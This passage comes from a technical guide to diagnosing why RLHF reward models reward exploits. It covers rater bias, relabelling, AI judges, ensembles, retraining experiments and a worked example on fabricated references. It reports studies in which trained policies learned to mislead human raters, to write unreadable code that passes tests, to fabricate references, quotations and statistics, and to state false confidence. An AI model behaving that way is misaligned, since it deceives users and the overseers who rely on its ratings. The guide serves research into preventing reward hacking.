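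| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of outputs that raters approved rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points in the three settings, in the table's order, while the share of correct outputs barely rose. The approved share minus the correct share equals the share wrongly approved minus the share wrongly rejected. This difference therefore grew by almost as much as approval did, which means the raters' errors shifted toward wrong approvals.

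The programming raters spent slightly longer on the optimized programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort does not explain this. The optimized programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass all the raters' tests. More votes would not have helped on the first row either, because at an individual error rate of 58.5%, a majority of three independent raters would be wrong about 63% of the time.

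The results are weaker evidence about what caused the exploit. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that neither reward model for the question-answering task had received the passage, so neither could check an answer against it. The policy received only the beginning of the passage, and by GPT-4o's estimate about 86–88% of these extracts did not contain enough information to answer the question.

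Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward model, full passages and a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the exploit disappeared. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. So the newer model or the added reasoning must also have helped prevent the exploit. They did not repeat the human study or test the task-specific reward model.

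The error rates still measure what those raters missed in those outputs. But a reward model that is not given the passage would reward convincing false arguments even if its raters had never made a mistake. The task-specific reward model was also trained on labels from people who worked without a time limit, not from the three-minute raters. Relabelling can show that an exploit fools people even when the reward model learned it for another reason, so the label audit has to accompany it.

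The programming experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the raters. Its reward was whether a program passed the two easiest tests, which the researchers chose to imitate people who wrote 2.4 simple tests on average. This reward correlated with human judgements at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two humans, while actual correctness correlated with human judgements at only 0.49. The reward closely matched the raters' mistaken judgements, which is the pattern of rater bias. However, Chandna and colleagues found that roughly 30% of the problem descriptions had been cut short, and they suggest that a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

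### Giving ordinary raters better tools

Developers can also turn ordinary raters into reference evaluators by giving them help. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested which kinds of help work for checking facts. Raters judged whether sentences from answers by Google's Gemini were accurate, and the researchers compared these judgments with labels from high-quality human raters on 1,918 sentences.

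Unassisted raters were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority votes 80.6%. An AI model with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for human majorities. Using human votes for those sentences and the AI for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then showed separate groups of raters different parts of the AI's work on the uncertain sentences. Search results with selected quotations raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%, and no other form of help gave a clear improvement. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did much better where the AI was right and significantly worse where it was wrong. The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy when it used majority votes from raters who had seen only the evidence.

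A developer who wants an independent check should show the evaluator evidence but not a verdict. An AI critique that praises a made-up reference, for example, could persuade the evaluator to keep a label that should flip, which would seem to confirm the original raters' judgment.

The benefit also depends on the raters' experience. In a later round, the same pool of raters had improved to 82.7% accuracy without help. Showing them evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and showing them the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate on the uncertain sentences. Practised raters may therefore be better reference evaluators than novices with an assistant. Each new batch of relabelling also needs new controls.

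*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports a similar comparison for preference labels. The same annotators checked three comparable sets of pairs with different amounts of help, and the researchers trained a reward model on each labelled set. The starting model had an average benchmark score of 71.0.

| What the annotators had | Change in score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and both responses | +0.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and the qualities to look for | +1.1 |
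| Also a strict procedure, with search engines and other tools | +3.2 |

Before the comparison, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain may be chance, but the last is too large for that. In the full procedure, annotators had to check facts with a search engine and had an AI model run code to test it, but they made the final decision themselves. In a separate test, AI models curated the pairs without human guidance, and the gain was only 0.1 points.

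### Drawing the learning curve twice

Corrected labels make a learning curve more informative. The developer trains one series of reward models on growing sets of pairs with the original labels and another on the same sets with the reference evaluator's labels, keeping the pretrained model, settings and random seeds the same.

A single flat curve could come from biased labels, slow learning, a reward model that is too small, or missing information in its input. The last three affect both the original-label and corrected-label series. If the exploit's score advantage stays near 0.9 with the original labels and falls to 0.1 with the corrected ones, the labels account for a difference of 0.8, even if neither curve extends far enough to show where it levels off.

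| Original labels | Corrected labels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The exploit fades | The exploit fades similarly | Too little data |
| The exploit persists | The exploit fades | Biased or noisy labels |
| The exploit persists | The exploit persists | Too few relevant pairs, a limit of the reward model, or an evaluator with the raters' bias |
| The exploit fades | The exploit persists | An evaluator who favours the exploit |

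The direction of the flips helps interpret the second row, because less noisy labels speed up learning even when the original raters had no bias.

The published result closest to this design is again in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which compared three versions of an early collection of 16 million pairs: the original pairs, only those whose labels passed the checks, and those pairs together with rejected ones whose labels had been flipped. The filtered data improved the reward model steadily, and adding the flipped pairs improved it further at every stage.

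In the finished project, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 26 million curated pairs averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. Adding pairs from the 14 million rejected ones, with their preference labels flipped, raised the average to 88.6. The added pairs contained useful information, but the wrong response had originally been marked as better.

This is good evidence that bad labels can flatten a learning curve, but it does not establish a bias among human raters. The researchers had used all the human-labelled pairs in the first stage, so the pool for the second stage, where the 12 million came in, had labels from other sources, many of them AI models. They also did not report whether the wrong labels favoured any particular feature, and correcting random errors would have helped too.

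These benchmark scores don't measure how often an optimized policy shows a particular exploit. The most relevant benchmark is RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models recognize the correct response when style favours the wrong one. On its hardest comparisons, the flipped pairs raised accuracy from 86.5% to 93.5%, while accuracy on the easy ones barely changed (97.0% to 97.6%). This is consistent with the second model relying less on style, although it had also seen more data.

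The project's checks would have missed some biases that the reward model shared with the original labels. In the second stage, the researchers kept a pair without relabelling it if its label matched their best reward model's ranking. If that model had also scored made-up references highly, the researchers would have kept labels that favoured them.

### AI judges as reference evaluators

AI judges are cheap enough to relabel a whole dataset, but they may choose responses with the exploit more often than the raters did. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same counterfactual pairs they had shown to people. The judges chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, while people were evenly split. The judges' choices also differed strongly from people's preferences on length and vagueness.

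If a developer had used such a judge to relabel those pairs, about 30 more labels per 100 would have flipped towards sycophancy than away from it. The developer might have concluded that the raters were biased against agreeable answers and "corrected" the labels. If the raters had already favoured sycophancy as much as the judge did, the flips would have balanced out and the raters would have appeared unbiased. Newer models may behave differently, so the developer should first test the judge on pairs where the intended standard has a clear answer.

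AI judges may also resemble the raters they are supposed to check. In Jha's study, three open-weight judges from two companies agreed with the crowdworkers 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts. Jha suggests that the judges may have learned from crowdworkers' preferences during training, but could not test this.

Details of the set-up had larger effects. Swapping the order of the responses reversed the judges' preference on 24–45% of pairs. When Jha changed only one judge's answer format, its new labels matched its earlier ones on 47% of 500 pairs. The judge switched from the first response to the second on 146 pairs and from the second to the first on 3. If the clean response had always come second, this shift would have looked like strong evidence of rater bias. Judging every pair in both orders guards against that mistake.

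### One judge or two

Random errors in a single judge cause a further problem when a developer uses the judge's scores to measure an ensemble's errors. The developer needs an outside measure because the ensemble's own scores cannot reveal an error that its members share. Afrin and Shihab show that noise in the outside measure looks exactly like a shared error.

Let $q$ be a response's true quality and $e_j$ the error of ensemble member $j$, leaving out constants that do not affect which response wins. The outside judge gives the response a score of $q + \eta$, where $\eta$ is random noise with variance $\tau^2$. If the developer treats that score as the truth, the measured error of member $j$ is

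$$(q + e_j) - (q + \eta) = e_j - \eta$$

The same $\eta$ enters the measured error of every member. If the noise is independent of the members' errors, the covariance between any two members becomes

$$\mathrm{Cov}(e_j - \eta,\; e_k - \eta) = \mathrm{Cov}(e_j, e_k) + \tau^2$$

Disagreement between members does not change, because the judge's noise $\eta$ cancels when the developer subtracts one member's score from another's. If five members have independent errors of variance 1, their average has an error variance of 0.20, but a judge with a noise variance of 0.5 would make it appear to be 0.70. The members' errors would also appear to have a correlation of 0.33, although the true correlation is zero.

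A second judge removes the effect. The developer measures member $j$ against the first judge and member $k$ against the second. If the judges' noises $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are independent of each other and of the members' errors, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(e_j - \eta_1,\; e_k - \eta_2) = \mathrm{Cov}(e_j, e_k)$$

In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the true error variance of the average was 0.625. The estimate from one judge was too high by roughly the variance of the judge's noise, while the estimate from two judges stayed within 0.002 of the true value.

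The correction depends on the two judges making unrelated errors. If their errors have a positive covariance, the estimate is too high by that amount. If both judges share the ensemble's bias toward made-up references, subtracting their scores removes that error from the measurement. Two language models are therefore a weak choice. Afrin and Shihab recommend judges that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact check and a held-out model. When they compared two learned judges from different families, the rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one of the judges must have been a poor measure of quality on the open-ended prompts.

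A catalogue search and a subject expert make a better pair for checking references because they are unlikely to make the same mistakes. The search can establish whether a title exists, and the expert can judge whether the work supports the claim.

A count of net flips is less sensitive to random noise because accidental flips in opposite directions largely cancel. Using two evaluators still helps identify which individual labels are wrong. If each mistakenly overturns 20% of correct labels, independently of the other, both will overturn the same correct label only 4% of the time.

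### Differences in knowledge and differences in taste

Experts may reject an answer because they know it is false or because they prefer another style. A physician might choose a terse, technical explanation over a plain one that patients understand better. If the answers are meant for patients, the physician's reversals of the original labels would not be corrections, even if they were consistent.

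The developer therefore has to write down the intended standard before relabelling begins. Asking evaluators to choose "the better answer" leaves too much to their judgment. A usable rule might be that an answer with an invented reference loses to an otherwise equal answer without one. In the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI's published guidelines served as the written standard.

It also helps to give the same kind of evaluator more information before switching to a different kind. Suppose ordinary raters choose answers with made-up references 60% of the time, similar raters given catalogue search results choose them 25% of the time, and experts given the same results choose them 15% of the time. The search results explain the 35-point drop between the two groups of ordinary raters, since their tastes are similar. The further 10-point drop among experts could reflect their knowledge or their taste,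 and their written reasons may show which.

Some exploits rely on rater preferences that no additional facts would change. For example, raters who like numbered lists already know that they are looking at a list. If experts relabel the data and prefer prose, the developer still has to decide whose preference the reward model should follow.

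## Retraining the reward model and combining the results

Relabelling shows what careful evaluators think of the exploited outputs, but not whether their labels would change the reward model's behaviour. To find out, the developer changes one suspected cause, retrains the reward model, optimizes against it again and measures how common the exploit is. This is the most direct of the six tests and usually the most expensive. It can still mislead, since an exploit sometimes disappears only because another has replaced it.

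### Four ways to retrain

The experiment has four versions, called arms, to tell the main causes apart. Each arm adds the same number of labels, say 2,000, to the original preference data.

| Arm | Added pairs | Raters | Pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More of the same | The original kind | The original kind | Original |
| Exploited outputs | Exploited outputs against clean answers | The original kind | Original |
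| Checked labels | Exploited outputs against clean answers | Reference evaluators | Original |
| New base model | The original kind | The original kind | Another family, similar size |

Each retraining run that adds data must add the same number of labels, because any extra data might help a little. If adding more of the original kind of data reduces the exploit, the cause is sampling error: the original data had relevant pairs but too few of them. If the exploit fades only when raters like the original ones judge exploited outputs, the likely cause is a coverage gap. If it persists after those labels are added and fades only when reference evaluators judge the same pairs, the raters are biased. If changing the base model but not the data changes the exploit rate, part of the exploit's score probably came from the pretrained model.

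Checked labels would counter the exploit whatever its cause, so they can't establish rater bias on their own. Bharadwaj and colleagues' retraining couldn't establish it for the same reason. The evidence for rater bias is the difference between the two sets of labels on identical pairs.

The optimized policy should generate both responses in each new pair, or the clean answer should be an edited copy of the exploited one. If another model wrote all the clean answers, the reward model could learn to recognize that model's style, which would introduce a response-source confound into the new pairs. None of the four arms removes such a confound from the original data, so removing it requires a fifth arm in which the same models write both the chosen and the rejected responses.

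New labels also have to outweigh old ones. Suppose the original data contains 3,000 pairs in which raters preferred the response with made-up references 60% of the time. Evaluators who look up the references prefer that response only 20% of the time. With fewer than 1,000 checked pairs, the combined labels would still favour the exploit, and the developer might wrongly conclude that checking doesn't help. With that many old pairs, replacing their labels is better than adding new ones.

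### Keeping the optimization equal

As with learning curves, every arm needs the same strength of optimization and several random seeds. With best-of-$n$ selection, the same $n$ always produces the same KL divergence from the starting model, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives as

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is 3.2 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms) for $n = 64$, whichever reward model is used for the selection. The developer should not compare a best-of-$n$ arm with a reinforcement learning arm at equal KL. In the same study, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ selection, both to improve the responses and to over-optimize them.

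### Retraining on the latest policy's outputs

Many developers already use iterated RLHF, which is similar to the exploited-outputs arm. In each round, people compare outputs from the latest policy, and the developer retrains the reward model and optimizes the policy against it again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how much over-optimization remains after four rounds.

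The experiments used AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for simulating human feedback with 52,000 instructions. In each round, a policy with 410 million parameters wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters chose the better one. A reward model with 70 million parameters learned from these choices, and the policy then trained against it for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. Most of the results come from eight random seeds.

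In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the starting model, and ended up below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance if each round's policy started from the original model. Training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far gave the best results. The gap between the learned score and the gold score narrowed each round, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds. Slight over-optimization remained after four rounds, whichever method the researchers used.

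Some of this improvement could come from having 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 also avoided the collapse, though they did not do quite as well. They had the same number of labels as in the first round, so the improvement must have come mostly from which outputs the gold model had judged. This is close to a direct test of labeling exploited outputs against labeling more outputs like the original ones, though it used only four seeds.

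Average scores don't show all of the mismatch that remained between learned and gold scores. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of the two and found that they diverged again far from the starting model in every round, most rapidly in the first.

A gold model supplied the labels, so there was no rater bias to remove. The experiment shows how far fresh comparisons can close a coverage gap. Some over-optimization remained, which is a reason not to blame the raters for every exploit that survives the exploited-outputs arm. The reward models' small size may explain some of it, since versions with 160 million parameters consistently scored higher. Human raters who like made-up references would presumably keep preferring them in every round.

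The result also depends on which policy the training starts from. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the latest policy instead of restarting, its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. With restarts, the policy improved every round on comparable data. If a developer continues training a policy that already has the exploit, the exploit could therefore persist even when the reward model no longer favours it.

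Iterated training also has a feedback loop, because the policy's outputs become the data for its next reward model. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) analyse this loop as a leader-follower game in *Explaining And Preventing Alignment Collapse In Iterative RLHF* and show that the standard method, which ignores the policy's influence on future reward models, can break down. For a diagnosis, it is simpler to collect one fixed batch of exploited outputs and use it in both arms that need one.

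### When another exploit takes over

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes how correcting one bias can strengthen another. A reward model usually overrates several features that are correlated in the policy's responses. If a correction lowers the reward for one, optimization can favour the others more.

A simple model makes this precise. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$, and the features of the starting model's responses are normally distributed. Weighting those responses by $e^{r/\lambda}$, as ideal training does, moves the average of each feature in proportion to its covariance with the reward. If a correction lowers the weight on $\phi_1$ by $w$, the average of another feature $\phi_j$ in the trained policy's responses changes by

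$$\Delta_j = -\frac{w}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_1, \phi_j)$$

If the two features tend to replace each other, their covariance is negative and $\phi_j$ becomes more common. With both features scaled to a standard deviation of 1, a correlation of $-0.5$, $w = 0.4$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, $\phi_j$ rises by 2 standard deviations.

To test this on a language model, Lamparth and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters against a public reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in a response. They ran each setting with four seeds.

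| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended. But under the strongest penalty, the policy was less accurate on open questions and more confident in its answers. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Training without the penalty had no such effect, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues think the policy shortened its responses by dropping expressions of doubt, which reward models already tend to penalize.

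That explanation is plausible but incomplete. Accuracy fell by 15 points while confidence rose by only 4, so most of the overconfidence came from additional wrong answers. The researchers did not check directly whether the reward model favoured stated confidence, and a harsh length penalty might reduce accuracy in some other way. The results also varied widely. Under the strongest penalty, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy on open questions was 29% to 52%.

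Retraining can also replace old exploits with new ones, as it did in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. The researchers added about 15,000 pairs on clinical counselling to the 30,000 original ones. In each new pair, only the rejected response contained any of the known exploits. The new reward model's accuracy on test pairs hardly changed (78.6%, from 78.5%). The new exploits may have come partly from how the researchers chose the preferred responses. These had to score in the top quarter on the original reward model, so the new pairs could have trained the new model to favour other things that the original overrated.

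The developer has to optimize again and examine the new outputs, because a better set of test pairs would not solve the problem. The covariance in the formula depends on the starting model's responses, so the same correction can improve one policy and give another a new exploit. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of responses from elsewhere can distinguish these outcomes, even if the developer knows the true quality of every response in that set. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases, and none had reported enough to rule out substitution.

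Another of their experiments shows how a fixed test can mislead. They applied a published length correction to five reward models, and the average correlation between score and length across a set of responses fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-$n$ selection compares responses to the same prompt, and among those the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the optimized outputs, and also suggest formatting and hedging. If the exploit is made-up references, it makes sense to track made-up statistics and quotations too. They cite a separate audit of the reward model from their length experiment, which found that the model scored answers higher when they included a fabricated quotation or invented supporting details, although an AI judge disfavored both. Since no list of features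 can be complete, reference evaluators should also judge the overall quality of the outputs.

If quality falls after a correction, the developer can try weaker versions of the correction. If a weaker version improves quality, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction probably removed something useful along with the bias.

### Expected results for each cause

The next table assumes that only one cause is at work and that the exploit is clearly bad by the intended standard.

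| Test | Sampling error | Coverage gap | Inherited bias | Response-source confound | Rater bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label audit | Few mixed pairs, with a chance majority for the exploit | Almost no mixed pairs | No preference for the exploit | No preference, but the models that wrote the chosen responses show the exploit more | The exploit wins |
| Learning curve | Score advantage shrinks | Little change | Often fades, sometimes very slowly | Persists or grows | Levels off at the raters' log-odds |
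| Ensemble | Members disagree if trained on resampled pairs | Members disagree, unless they extrapolate alike | Agreement within a model family, often not between families | Agreement | Agreement |
| Held-out humans | Prefer the clean answer | Prefer the clean answer | Prefer the clean answer | Prefer the clean answer | Prefer the exploit |
| Relabelling | About the same net flips as from a second ordinary rater | Few original pairs to relabel | Few net flips | Few net flips | Many net flips against the exploit |
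| Retraining | More of the same helps | Exploited outputs help | A new base model helps | Balancing the response sources helps | Only checked labels help |

Labels on exploited outputs train the reward model directly on what raters think of those outputs, so retraining with them can correct sampling error, inherited bias and response-source confounds as well as a coverage gap. If the exploit fades in the retraining arm, the developer can rule out rater bias as the main cause, but needs the other arms and the label audit to identify a coverage gap.

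### Diagnosing the made-up references

The numbers in this example are invented. A policy ends many of its answers with a list of made-up references, and its reward model scores an answer 1.5 points higher with the list than without it.

The developer begins with the label audit. The preference data has 60,000 pairs, and a script finds 1,500 in which only one response has a reference list. A catalogue search shows that the list is made up in 40 of them. Raters preferred the response with the made-up list in 23 of these 40 pairs, or 58%, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Forty pairs are too few to tell whether the raters are biased, and the small number suggests a coverage gap in the preference data.

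The next two tests need only computing time, and their results seem to point to rater bias. On the learning curve, the score advantage stays close to 1.5 as the data grows from 15,000 to 60,000 pairs. Five reward models built on the same pretrained model give made-up lists an advantage of 1.3 to 1.7, and they disagree no more on these lists than on ordinary pairs. A developer who stopped here might blame the raters for the whole advantage and start rewriting their instructions.

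That conclusion is corrected by having held-out raters compare 400 answers with and without a made-up list. They choose the version with the list 60% of the time, which corresponds to a score advantage of 0.4 (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 0.6). This preference explains only about a quarter of the advantage the reward model gives the lists. The ensemble's agreement was misleading because its members had all extrapolated from genuine lists in the same way. The learning curve was flat because even the full dataset had only 40 relevant pairs.

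Evaluators who look up the references then judge the same 400 pairs and choose the list 20% of the time. They overturn 192 choices that favoured the list and 32 that favoured the answer without it, a net 160 against the list. A second group of ordinary raters overturns 98 and 94 respectively, a net 4 against the list. So the raters are biased, but their bias can't explain the whole score.

Finally, the developer runs the four retraining arms with 2,000 new labels each, keeping the 400 test pairs out of the training data. The reward models' scores have the same spread on ordinary responses, so the same $\lambda$ puts equal pressure on every policy. Made-up lists appear in 5% of the starting model's answers. The exploit rates follow from the formula for ideal training, assuming that only the presence of a made-up list affects an answer's score.

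| Reward model | Score advantage | Exploit rate, $\lambda = 1$ | Exploit rate, $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 19% | Almost 100% |
| More of the same | 1.5 | 19% | Almost 100% |
| New base model | 1.4 | 18% | Almost 100% |
| Exploited outputs | 0.4 | 7% | 74% |
| Checked labels | −1.3 | 1% | Almost 0% |

Adding more of the same preference data has no effect, and changing the base model makes little difference. Adding ordinary raters' labels on the exploited outputs lowers the score advantage by 1.1, and having evaluators check the references lowers it by another 1.7. The coverage gap therefore accounts for about 40% of the total error and rater bias for about 60%.

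The exploit rates would give a different split. At $\lambda = 1$, closing the coverage gap produces about two-thirds of the fall in the exploit rate, but at $\lambda = 0.1$ it produces only about a quarter. The score advantage is the better measure of how much each cause contributes, because it does not depend on how hard the developer optimizes. The exploit rate shows how much each remedy would matter in practice. Under strong optimization, a developer who only closed the coverage gap would still find made-up references in three-quarters of the answers. Removing both causes requires new outputs and raters who look up the references.

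The developer also checks the answers for other exploits. At $\lambda = 0.1$, made-up statistics appear in 4% of answers from the policy trained with more labels of the same kind and in 11% of answers from the policy trained with checked labels. The checked pairs taught the reward model to penalize invented references, but not invented evidence in general. The developer collects pairs with made-up statistics, has the evaluators check those too, and repeats the retraining.
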